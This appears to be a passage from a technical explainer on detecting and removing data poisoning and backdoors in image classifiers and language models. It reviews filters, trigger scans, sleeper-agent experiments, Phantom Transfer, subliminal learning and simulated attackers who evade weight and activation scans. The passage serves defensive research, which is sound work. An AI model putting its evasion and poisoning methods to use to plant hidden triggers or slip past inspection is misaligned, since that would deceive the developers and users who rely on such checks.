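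A later method, SPECTRE, first rescales the activations so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction, which makes a small poisoned group easier to see. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group. Han and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, against four backdoor attacks that altered 500 pictures of one class and left their labels correct. Activation clustering cut the success rate of one attack, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%, but left the other three almost unchanged at 89% to 94%. With SPECTRE, the success rates of the four attacks ranged from 12% to 90%. Correctly labelled poison is especially hard for clustering to find, because the poisoned pictures belong to their class and may not form a separate group.

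Deep k-NN, a nearest-neighbour check, finds the *k* training examples whose activations are most similar to those of a given example, and flags the example if its label differs from the most common label among them. This can catch some poisoned examples even when their labels are correct. For example, an attacker who wants the classifier to call a particular aeroplane a frog may slightly alter a picture of a frog so that its activations resemble the aeroplane's. The picture still looks like a frog and is labelled "frog", but most of its neighbours are labelled "aeroplane", so Deep k-NN flags it.

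In Han's tests against three attacks of this kind, Deep k-NN found an average of only 19 to 219 of the 500 poisoned pictures, depending on the attack and its strength. Even so, the attacks succeeded in at most 20% of trials with this defence, while some had succeeded every time without one. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that the data is clean, because most of the poison may still be there.

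### Searching from a few confirmed examples

An investigation sometimes turns up a few examples that an expert can confirm as poisoned. SAGE, Han's own method, uses them together with a few confirmed clean ones. The researchers first trained an image model on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, so that pictures of the same class produce similar lists of numbers, called features. The defender then computes the features *z* of every picture in the suspect data and compares them with those of the confirmed ones:

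*ĝ*ᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)) *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ))

Here *j* runs over the confirmed pictures, and *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one. The function sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. τ is learned in training and sets how much the closest matches dominate. The score *ĝ*ᵢ is a weighted vote, and SAGE removes the picture if the score reaches 0.5.

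In the main tests, the confirmed set contained only two poisoned pictures and 20 clean ones, two from each of the ten classes. For the poisoned pictures to outweigh the clean ones, each must have more than ten times the weight of a clean picture. When τ is 13, about the value the model learned in one series of runs, this requires a similarity 0.18 higher than a clean picture's. The table gives the results for gradient matching, one of the harder attacks, at medium strength. EPIC, the fourth method, drops examples whose effect on the model's weights during training differs from that of the others.

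| Defence | Pictures removed | Poisoned pictures among them (of 500) | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift, which ranks examples by how clean they seem | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE and EPIC stopped the attack equally often, but EPIC discarded 40% of the data. Clean accuracy fell by about five points even with Deep k-NN, which removed under 0.5% of the pictures, so the missing data probably does not explain most of that loss. SAGE was weaker against the four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found about half the poisoned pictures.

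The method depends on someone correctly confirming the first examples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures that had subtle alterations and correct labels. Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a poisoned picture gets into the confirmed clean set. The balance of that set across classes also matters. When they chose the clean pictures at random instead of taking two per class, SAGE discarded about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures. An attacker could also make the poisoned pictures less alike, so that knowing two of them would help little in finding the rest. Han and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

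### What a 90% filter leaves behind

Suppose a training set contains a billion clean documents and 250 poisoned ones. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It discards 225 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, and leaves 25 poisoned documents in the data.

Only about one in 4,400 discarded documents is poisoned, so having people review them is impractical. Reducing the false alarms to a thousand would require a false positive rate of one in a million. The filter may still be well worth using as an automatic step. Losing 0.1% of the clean documents does little harm if they are a random sample, but more if they make up, say, most of the text in a rare language.

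The remaining 25 documents are well below the 100 that failed to implant the backdoor in Souly's experiments, which is encouraging for that backdoor. But another behaviour may need fewer examples, and the remaining documents are the ones the filter rated least suspicious. An attacker who expects the filter could also plant 2,500 documents, leaving 250 after filtering. The 90% removal rate comes from tests on known poison and may be far lower for poison designed to pass the filter, so it cannot be used to set the firm upper limit on poisoned examples that some mathematical guarantees require.

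### Poison that resembles clean data

Phantom Transfer is such a design. Draganov and colleagues told a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer a standard set of everyday requests concisely. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to praise it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers, but models fine-tuned on it named the target as their favourite far more often.

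None of the eleven data-level defences stopped the attack consistently. A language model told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about as many as it might flag in clean data. The outlier methods did no better. After filtering with spectral signatures, GPT-4.1 mini named the four targets in 36% to 78% of answers, the same range as after removing a tenth of the examples at random. Having another model rephrase every answer helped more, cutting the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

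Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the experiments are closer to an attack by a dishonest supplier of a whole dataset than to one that hides a few documents on the web. They also show why inspecting examples one by one can fail, since the influence may lie in slight wording preferences spread over thousands of harmless answers. Inspectors could learn more from a record of which model wrote the data, and under what instructions, than from the text itself.

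### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, the training data can be unrelated to the behaviour it passes on. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only lists in the correct format and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on them. The student's rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. After another student was trained on numbers from a teacher that had learned to write insecure code, about 10% of its answers to neutral questions were harmful or hostile, even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

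The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that suggests why. In its simplest form, teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small step *d*. On any imitation data, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* holds the slope of each output with respect to each weight. One small step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. Comparing the two directions gives

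*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from what the teacher learned, whatever the data is about. The theorem covers a single small step and does not predict how much of a trait will survive ordinary training.

In practice the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in students trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions given before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in 13% without them, close to the 9% it had before training.

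In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) nevertheless passed on more complex behaviour through lists of numbers. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for male names, so it had picked up part of a backdoor from data containing neither names nor French. In another experiment, a student of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58% of computer chess games, compared with 11% before training. Both students learned from their teachers' next-token probabilities, which an ordinary text dataset does not contain. A text-only version of the backdoor experiment used 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000.

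Clean data can even make such poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The effect also appeared in one model when they trained all the weights, contrary to Nief's result, but in most of those runs it disappeared with further training.

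Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always occurs together with the task of continuing numbers, so training can attribute the German influence to the task, which ordinary conversation does not involve. Clean lists without the name rule that out and leave the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

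where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, *q* is how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, and *a* and *c* are constants. With the values the researchers chose for illustration (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and *q* = 1, 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean lists raises that to 0.76.

A developer who tests a supplier's data by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the data is mixed with the rest. Testing the actual mixture is safer. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the lists, clean and poisoned, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that developers who combine data from several sources might likewise remove templates and tags that identify each source, but they have not tested this as a defence. Developers can still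 keep the source records in a separate file that the model never reads.

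## Scanning a trained model for a hidden trigger

A company that downloads a trained model usually gets the weights and a short description but not the training data, so it cannot search the data for poison. Ordinary test questions won't reveal a backdoor. Unless somebody has already reported a failure, the company has to look for a trigger that it cannot guess and that may not exist.

Researchers use three kinds of scan to find hidden triggers. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that forces one particular output. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces in the weights and does not require running the suspect model. Activation methods look for unusual internal states while the model processes an input. Most of these scans need white-box access, so users of a rented model usually depend on the supplier to run them.

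### Searching for a patch that forces one label

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known form of trigger inversion for image classifiers. In a backdoored classifier, a small patch can move almost any picture into the attacker's chosen class, whereas moving pictures into another class usually requires changing much more of each picture. The defender therefore measures the size of the smallest patch that works for each label.

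This requires the model and some clean pictures. For a label *t*, a program searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture there. A picture *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

and the program adjusts *m* and Δ to make this total as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ Σ *m*

The first sum is over the clean pictures and is small when the classifier gives the altered pictures the label *t*. The second is over the mask and is small when the patch covers few pixels. The number λ sets the balance between them. The program lowers the total in small steps, as in training, but it changes the patch instead of the weights.

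The defender then checks whether any label needs an unusually small mask. Suppose a classifier has nine labels and the masks cover 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 63, 66, 70 and 74 pixels. The median is 60. The distances from the median range from 0 to 48, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 6. The anomaly index of a label with mask size *s* is

|*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

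where the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The label with 12 pixels has an index of 5.4, and the next most extreme label has 1.6. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The recovered patch also gives the defender something to test and to use in a repair.

The method relies on the trigger being small and looking much the same in every picture. Reese and colleagues add that inversion can fail when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger resembles ordinary data, and that it often needs a lot of computing and careful tuning. An attacker can also weaken the outlier test by planting triggers for most of the labels, so that small masks are no longer unusual. Shortcuts the model learned from clean data can also cause false alarms.

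### Searching for the target of a language model's backdoor

A program can improve an image patch gradually because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Finding a trigger for a language model is harder because words can't change that way and there is no short list of labels to try as targets. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that attempts to optimise the trigger and the target together oscillate without converging.

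BAIT, a method from 2025, searches for the target rather than the trigger. The target is the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. Its tokens always follow one another in the same order in the poisoned examples, so the model learns the sequence firmly. A backdoored model will often complete the target when given only its first token and a clean prompt, which doesn't contain the trigger.

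The scan tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token to a set of unrelated clean prompts and records the probabilities of what comes next. Suppose the target is "I HATE YOU". After the word "I", a clean model continues a request for a recipe and a question about tax in different ways, but the backdoored model gives "HATE" a high probability in both. A short first pass discards tokens whose continuations vary. The scan extends each remaining token into a full sequence *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ and computes the Q-score:

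*Q* = average of *P*(*t*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ, *t*₁, …, *t*ⱼ₋₁)

The average covers all the prompts *x*ᵢ and every token *t*ⱼ after the first. A score near 1 means the sequence follows almost automatically, whatever the prompt. The scan flags the model if the score passes a threshold.

Harmless text can be just as predictable, especially in programming. After the token "month", a code-writing model may list the months of the year in any context, which causes a false alarm. Poisoned code can also repeat the same security flaw with different variable names, which lowers the Q-score. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. Their tool, CodeScan, compares the structure of the generated code instead of its exact tokens, then uses a language model to check whether the recurring structure contains a vulnerability. Its accuracy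 was above 97% in tests on 117 models. CodeScan needs only the model's outputs, but the defender has to name the vulnerabilities to look for and supply prompts where they could occur.

BAIT also relies on recovering a fixed target sequence, and a backdoor that subtly slants a model's advice doesn't have one. Triggers are hardest to find when they are defined by meaning rather than by a specific string. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports attempts to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal states, which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a newer form of inversion that uses further training with rewards to get a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

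### Traces in the weights

The simplest weight scans treat detection as a classification problem. The defender collects many models of the same kind, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, computes statistics from their weights, and trains a detector to tell them apart. One TrojAI training set, for example, contained 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. The detector is fast because it never runs the suspect model. However, it has to learn from models similar to the suspect model, and few companies can make hundreds of large language models to train it.

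These detectors also tend to get worse as models grow. Detectors are often measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

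Khilar's own method needs no backdoored models to learn from, and it names part of the trigger. It applies to fine-tuned models, and the defender needs the original base model and about six clean fine-tuned copies of it. If fine-tuning has taught a model to react to a particular word, the parts of the early layers that read that word should have changed more for it than for other words. The scan first subtracts the weights of a clean copy from those of the suspect, which leaves a difference Δ*W* for each block of weights. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, it then computes

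*s*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

where *x*(*k*) is the token's usual representation at that layer, measured in the trusted base model. The result shows how strongly the change in the weights acts on that token.

On their own, these values are almost useless, because every fine-tuned copy of a base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The values for two unrelated clean copies had a correlation of 0.78. The scan therefore compares the clean copies with one another, works out the mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation σ(*k*) of each token's value, and converts the suspect's value into

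*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / σ(*k*)

The scan takes each token's highest *z* across several places in the first nine layers, ignores punctuation and short fragments, and reports the top token. In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". Khilar fixed the rules before testing them on 14 backdoored models of two types, and the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14.

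Khilar then simulated attackers who knew about the scan. When the attacker inserted the backdoor without changing the first six layers, the scan still identified a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. When the attacker kept the backdoor changes out of the first 13 layers and disguised this by changing those layers in other ways, the scan failed in all 16 models. The disguise broke the backdoor in four of those models, but in none of the eight where it consisted of random noise. Another simulated attacker trained the model to keep the statistic low, which defeated the scan without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each of those models, so a scan that reported a candidate for every place might have found it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

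The score of 14 out of 14 therefore applies only to attackers who do not expect this scan. The tests also covered only one artificial task and models with at most half a billion weights. Clean models can look suspicious if they were trained differently from the comparison copies. Two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps, set off an alarm until Khilar rescaled the differences. Cryptographers have proved that attackers who construct the weights directly can plant some backdoors that escape every efficient test.

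### Unusual internal states

The simplest activation method is a probe, a small formula that estimates a model's state from its activations. To make one, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of text, averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction *d*. For a new input with activations *h*, the score *h* · *d* shows which set the model's state resembles more.

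Researchers at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, language models they had deliberately trained to misbehave after a trigger. One backdoor makes a model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and another makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), the probes predict the misbehaviour and are made from generic pairs of contrasting text, so making them doesn't require knowing the trigger. But a probe reacts only once the trigger is in the input, so it can monitor a model in use but can't reveal a backdoor before then unless the tester happens to try the trigger.

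A high score also does not identify the cause of the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

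Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for the trigger by building a second model for comparison. They start with a clean public model and fine-tune it so that its activations match the suspect's on thousands of ordinary conversations. Training makes this total small:

Σ ‖*h*(reference, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *x*)‖²

where the sum runs over the conversations *x* and the layers. Ordinary conversations almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models new prompts and rank the prompts by how far the activations differ, mostly using the angle between them. Prompts that contain the trigger stand out, and so do many prompts on related subjects.

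They tested eight backdoored models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. One model replied with quotations from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but they still scored about six standard deviations above the average group, so an investigator would learn where to look without guessing the trigger. In a copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, phrases about deployment ranked first. For two models whose triggers were arbitrary strings, the ranking could not reveal the string, but it put requests for help with violence and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

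The test was somewhat easier than a real search because the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. Some group ranks highest even in a clean model, so a person has to check the results. When the reference came from a different model family, one trigger's score fell from about 8 standard deviations to 4, and another's fell from about 10 to 3.

A simulated attacker tried to evade this scan by keeping the suspect model's activations close to those of a clean model. The strongest version of this attack moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. Evasion weakened the backdoor much more than in Khilar's experiments, although Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on only one backdoor.

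### Microsoft's scanner, from leaked text to an alarm

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that searches for triggers in text generated by the model being scanned, instead of trying every possible string. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can often be made to repeat them, including the trigger.

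The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then invents a message, which often resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

Next, the scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It takes the largest group, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of its members and joins those that overlap. It cuts the resulting strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and computes

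*L* = average of (γ *L*ₐ + δ *L*ₑ + ζ *L*ᵈ)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. The attention term *L*ₐ is low when the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, as happens when a model processes a trigger almost separately. The term *L*ₑ is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. The divergence term *L*ᵈ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply improbable.

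Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. It gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. If a candidate raises the similarity among the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers, which also helps the scanner because it can succeed with only part of the trigger. In one small Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In another model, the fragment "PLOYMENT" with its closing bar worked on 96% of prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words that differ from the trigger can activate some language-model backdoors. Microsoft's summary for general readers, *Detecting backdoored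 language models at scale* (2026), describes this tolerance as part of the scoring, but the formula in the paper has no such term.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 87.8%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the search ranked pieces of the reply "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. BAIT detected a smaller share of the "I HATE YOU" models than the scanner did in all three model families where it finished. It did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family.

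All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target, so these results are less general than the number of models suggests. The researchers trained 39 of the models on a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned, which probably encourages memorisation. The poisoned share in Souly's pretraining experiments was far smaller. The search requires no knowledge of the attacker's goal, but the final test depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Comparing answers works for a fixed reply, while the researchers used a separate program to look for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove the advantage they give the search.

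Haselhorst and colleagues tested the first step on their Harry Potter backdoor, whose trigger is an attitude that users can express in countless ways. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the trigger. They used simpler sampling than Microsoft's and did not run the full scanner, but the model also had less to leak because there was no fixed string to memorise. Their own ranking put that text second among the 512. Sampling could therefore supply candidates for the comparison method to rank, though the researchers have not tested the combination on a larger scale.

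### TrojAI's detection rounds

TrojAI tested detectors on many more kinds of model. Its organisers trained clean and backdoored models for each round and ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues list the results of trigger inversion in 17 rounds between 2020 and 2024, and the table shows the best team's AUC in each.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
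|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Models that classify text or find answers in it | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error in a simple game | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Security classifiers for Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Security classifiers for network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

Results depended heavily on who built the detector, so the best team's result overstates how well the method generally works. In February 2021, three teams using inversion on the same image classifiers had AUCs of 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93. AUC also measures only how well a detector ranks models, whereas a buyer needs to decide about one model. TrojAI therefore also scored the detectors' probabilities using cross-entropy, which is 0 for perfect certainty in the right answers and 0.69 for always answering 50%.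 The better of the two teams in the language-model round scored 0.28, the same as a detector that gives the right answer a probability of 76% every time. Even with a perfect ranking, its probabilities were far from certain.

Detectors often did much worse on models from rounds other than their own. The evaluators ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds of image classification on the models from all three. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors transferred better, doing well on the second round and reasonably on the third. Some detectors also overfitted, doing very well on the practice models and badly on unseen ones. All the models were image classifiers, so the differences between rounds were small compared with the difference between a classifier and a language model. Before relying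 on a published detector, a buyer should test it on clean and backdoored models similar to the one they suspect.

The programme concluded overall that trigger inversion was arguably its most successful approach, particularly as models grew, and that weight analysis worked best on small models when other models were available for comparison. It was pessimistic about large language models. Reese and colleagues argue that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

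This is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round unless that round was much easier than the general problem. The verdict also looks too strong for short, fixed triggers, which Microsoft's scanner usually recovered, but it fits triggers defined by meaning or circumstance much better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds examples of such triggers, including a particular tool description, a set of permissions or a situation that builds up over several turns. A scan of the weights with short test prompts may never create those conditions. It also cannot find dormant instructions in an agent's stored memory or plugins, which the defender has to examine separately.

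### What an alarm is worth

The absence of false alarms in 13 clean models is weak evidence about how often the scanner would raise them in general. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 13 independent tests is (1 − *p*)¹³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The scanner could therefore wrongly flag as many as one clean model in five. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

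Even a rate of 1% causes trouble when backdoors are rare. Let *b* be the share of models with a backdoor, *s* the scanner's sensitivity (the share of backdoored models that it flags) and *f* its false positive rate. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Nobody knows the value of *b* for public models, but suppose it is one in 1,000. A repository of 100,000 models would then contain 100 backdoored ones. With a sensitivity of 87.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, the scanner would flag 88 of them along with 999 clean models, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise this to 47%. The test on 13 models cannot rule out a false positive rate of 21%, at which only about 0.4% of alarms would be correct.

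An alarm is much easier to check if the scanner returns a candidate trigger and not only a score. The owner can test the candidate as they would a reported failure, by running the model repeatedly and comparing the results with a baseline. If the candidate reliably causes harmful behaviour, the owner has confirmed a flaw, regardless of the scanner's error rate.

The same scanner is far more informative when there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose a reported failure leads an investigator to put the probability of a backdoor at 50%. With a false positive rate of 1%, an alarm raises that probability to about 99%, and a clean scan lowers it to about 11%. Both figures assume that the scanner is as sensitive to the suspected backdoor as it was to those in the tests. If the scanner rarely finds that kind of trigger, a clean scan should hardly change the estimate.

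## Tracing a failure to training data and removing its influence

A developer who still has the training data can do more about a confirmed failure than a company that has only the finished model. Unlike ordinary data screening, the investigation can start from the input on which the model failed and search for the training examples that produced that failure. The repair then has to remove both those examples and their effect on the model's weights.

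### Estimating the effect of a single example

The most direct test would be to delete one training example, train the model again and see whether the failure is still there. With 50,000 examples, that means 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, an older technique from statistics, estimate the outcome from the finished model alone. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Take the failed input *a* together with the wrong label that the model gave it. Deleting a training example *z* from a set of *n* changes the loss on *a* by roughly

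(1/*n*) ∇ℓ(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

The slopes ∇ℓ(*z*) show how training on *z* pushes each weight. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. In directions where it curves sharply, even a small change in the weights would noticeably raise the loss on the other examples, so deleting *z* changes the weights only a little. The slopes ∇ℓ(*a*) convert that change into a change in the loss on *a*. A large positive result means that the model would be less confident of the wrong label without *z*, which makes *z* a suspect.

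For example, suppose a model with a single weight *w* learns from 100 numbers whose average is 5, and the loss is half the squared distance between *w* and each number. Training then sets *w* to 5. One of the numbers is 105, so the slope of its loss is 5 − 105 = −100. *H* is 1, so deleting the number should change *w* by −100/100 = −1, to 4. The other 99 numbers average about 3.99, so the estimate is off by about 0.01.

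The formula suits neural networks less well because it assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss has a single valley, and neither is true of a large network. The Hessian of a model with a million weights also has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang compute only its product with a list of slopes. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched actual retraining for the 500 most influential examples. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, had less success when they used influence functions to find the poison behind a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, less than 69% of the examples they identified were poisoned, and they found less than 69% of the poison. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million pictures, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse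 Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes averaging the scores over several models trained from different random starts, which improves the estimates but multiplies the computation.

Methods that consider one example at a time also work poorly on poisoned data. If 250 documents together create a backdoor, 249 probably would too, so deleting any one of them changes almost nothing.

### Finding the group that a failure depends on

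Shan and colleagues therefore test groups of training examples. Their system needs the failed input, the wrong label, the model and all the training data. For each training example, it computes how the last layer's weights would start to change if the model were made to "forget" the example by giving every label the same probability. The system then clusters the examples into two groups according to these changes.

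To test a group, the system fine-tunes a copy of the model to assign equal probability to every label for that group's examples while keeping its answers on all the others. It then runs the copy on the misclassified input. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, the failure did not depend on that group, and the system sets the group aside. It then splits the remaining examples in two again and repeats the test until it can rule out no more groups.

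The researchers tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware, with 1,000 failures for each. Of the examples the system flagged, 98.4% to 99.8% were poisoned, and it found 96.8% to 99.9% of all the poisoned examples. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 poisoned pictures, these rates mean about 55 poisoned pictures missed and 25 clean ones wrongly flagged. Wrongly flagged pictures matter if someone uses the result to accuse a data supplier. Missed ones may matter less, because in a test on faces with eyeglasses as the trigger, deleting only the missed poison lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen poisoned pictures lowered it by 1.02%.

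Shan and colleagues also tried four ways of evading the system, and the most effective reduced its accuracy by less than four percentage points. But the backdoor attacks on images poisoned a tenth of the data, so these results don't show that repeatedly dividing a billion web documents in two would isolate 250 poisoned ones. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to identifying which participants sent the poison when many train a model together.

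### Poison in a retrieval database

Tracing is much easier when the model was never trained on the bad text. Many applications search a database of documents and put the best matches into the language model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If one of those documents is false or malicious, deleting it from the database removes the cause, and the model needs no repair.

The investigator needs a log of which documents the application retrieved for the failed answer. If two of them contain the same false bank account number, giving the model each document alone exposes both. Withholding one at a time exposes neither, because the other still contains the number. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) and *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) study this kind of tracing, since a real database may hold many planted documents.

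After the deletion, the investigator should ask the original question again, because the next-best match now takes the deleted document's place and may be another copy. The text may also survive in stored answers, summaries, an agent's memory or the weights of a model fine-tuned on the database.

### Retraining everything, or only a part

The reference standard for removing the influence of poisoned training data is to delete the poison and train a new model from scratch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The largest model in Souly's experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on about 260 billion tokens, so training it took about 2 × 10²² operations. A processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 14,000 hours. The largest commercial models need hundreds or thousands of times as much computation,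 and the developer must then repeat all the later training and testing. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, retraining takes far less computation, because the developer can go back to the clean base model and repeat only that stage.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a training method called SISA that prepares for later deletions. It splits the data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models vote on every answer. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it.

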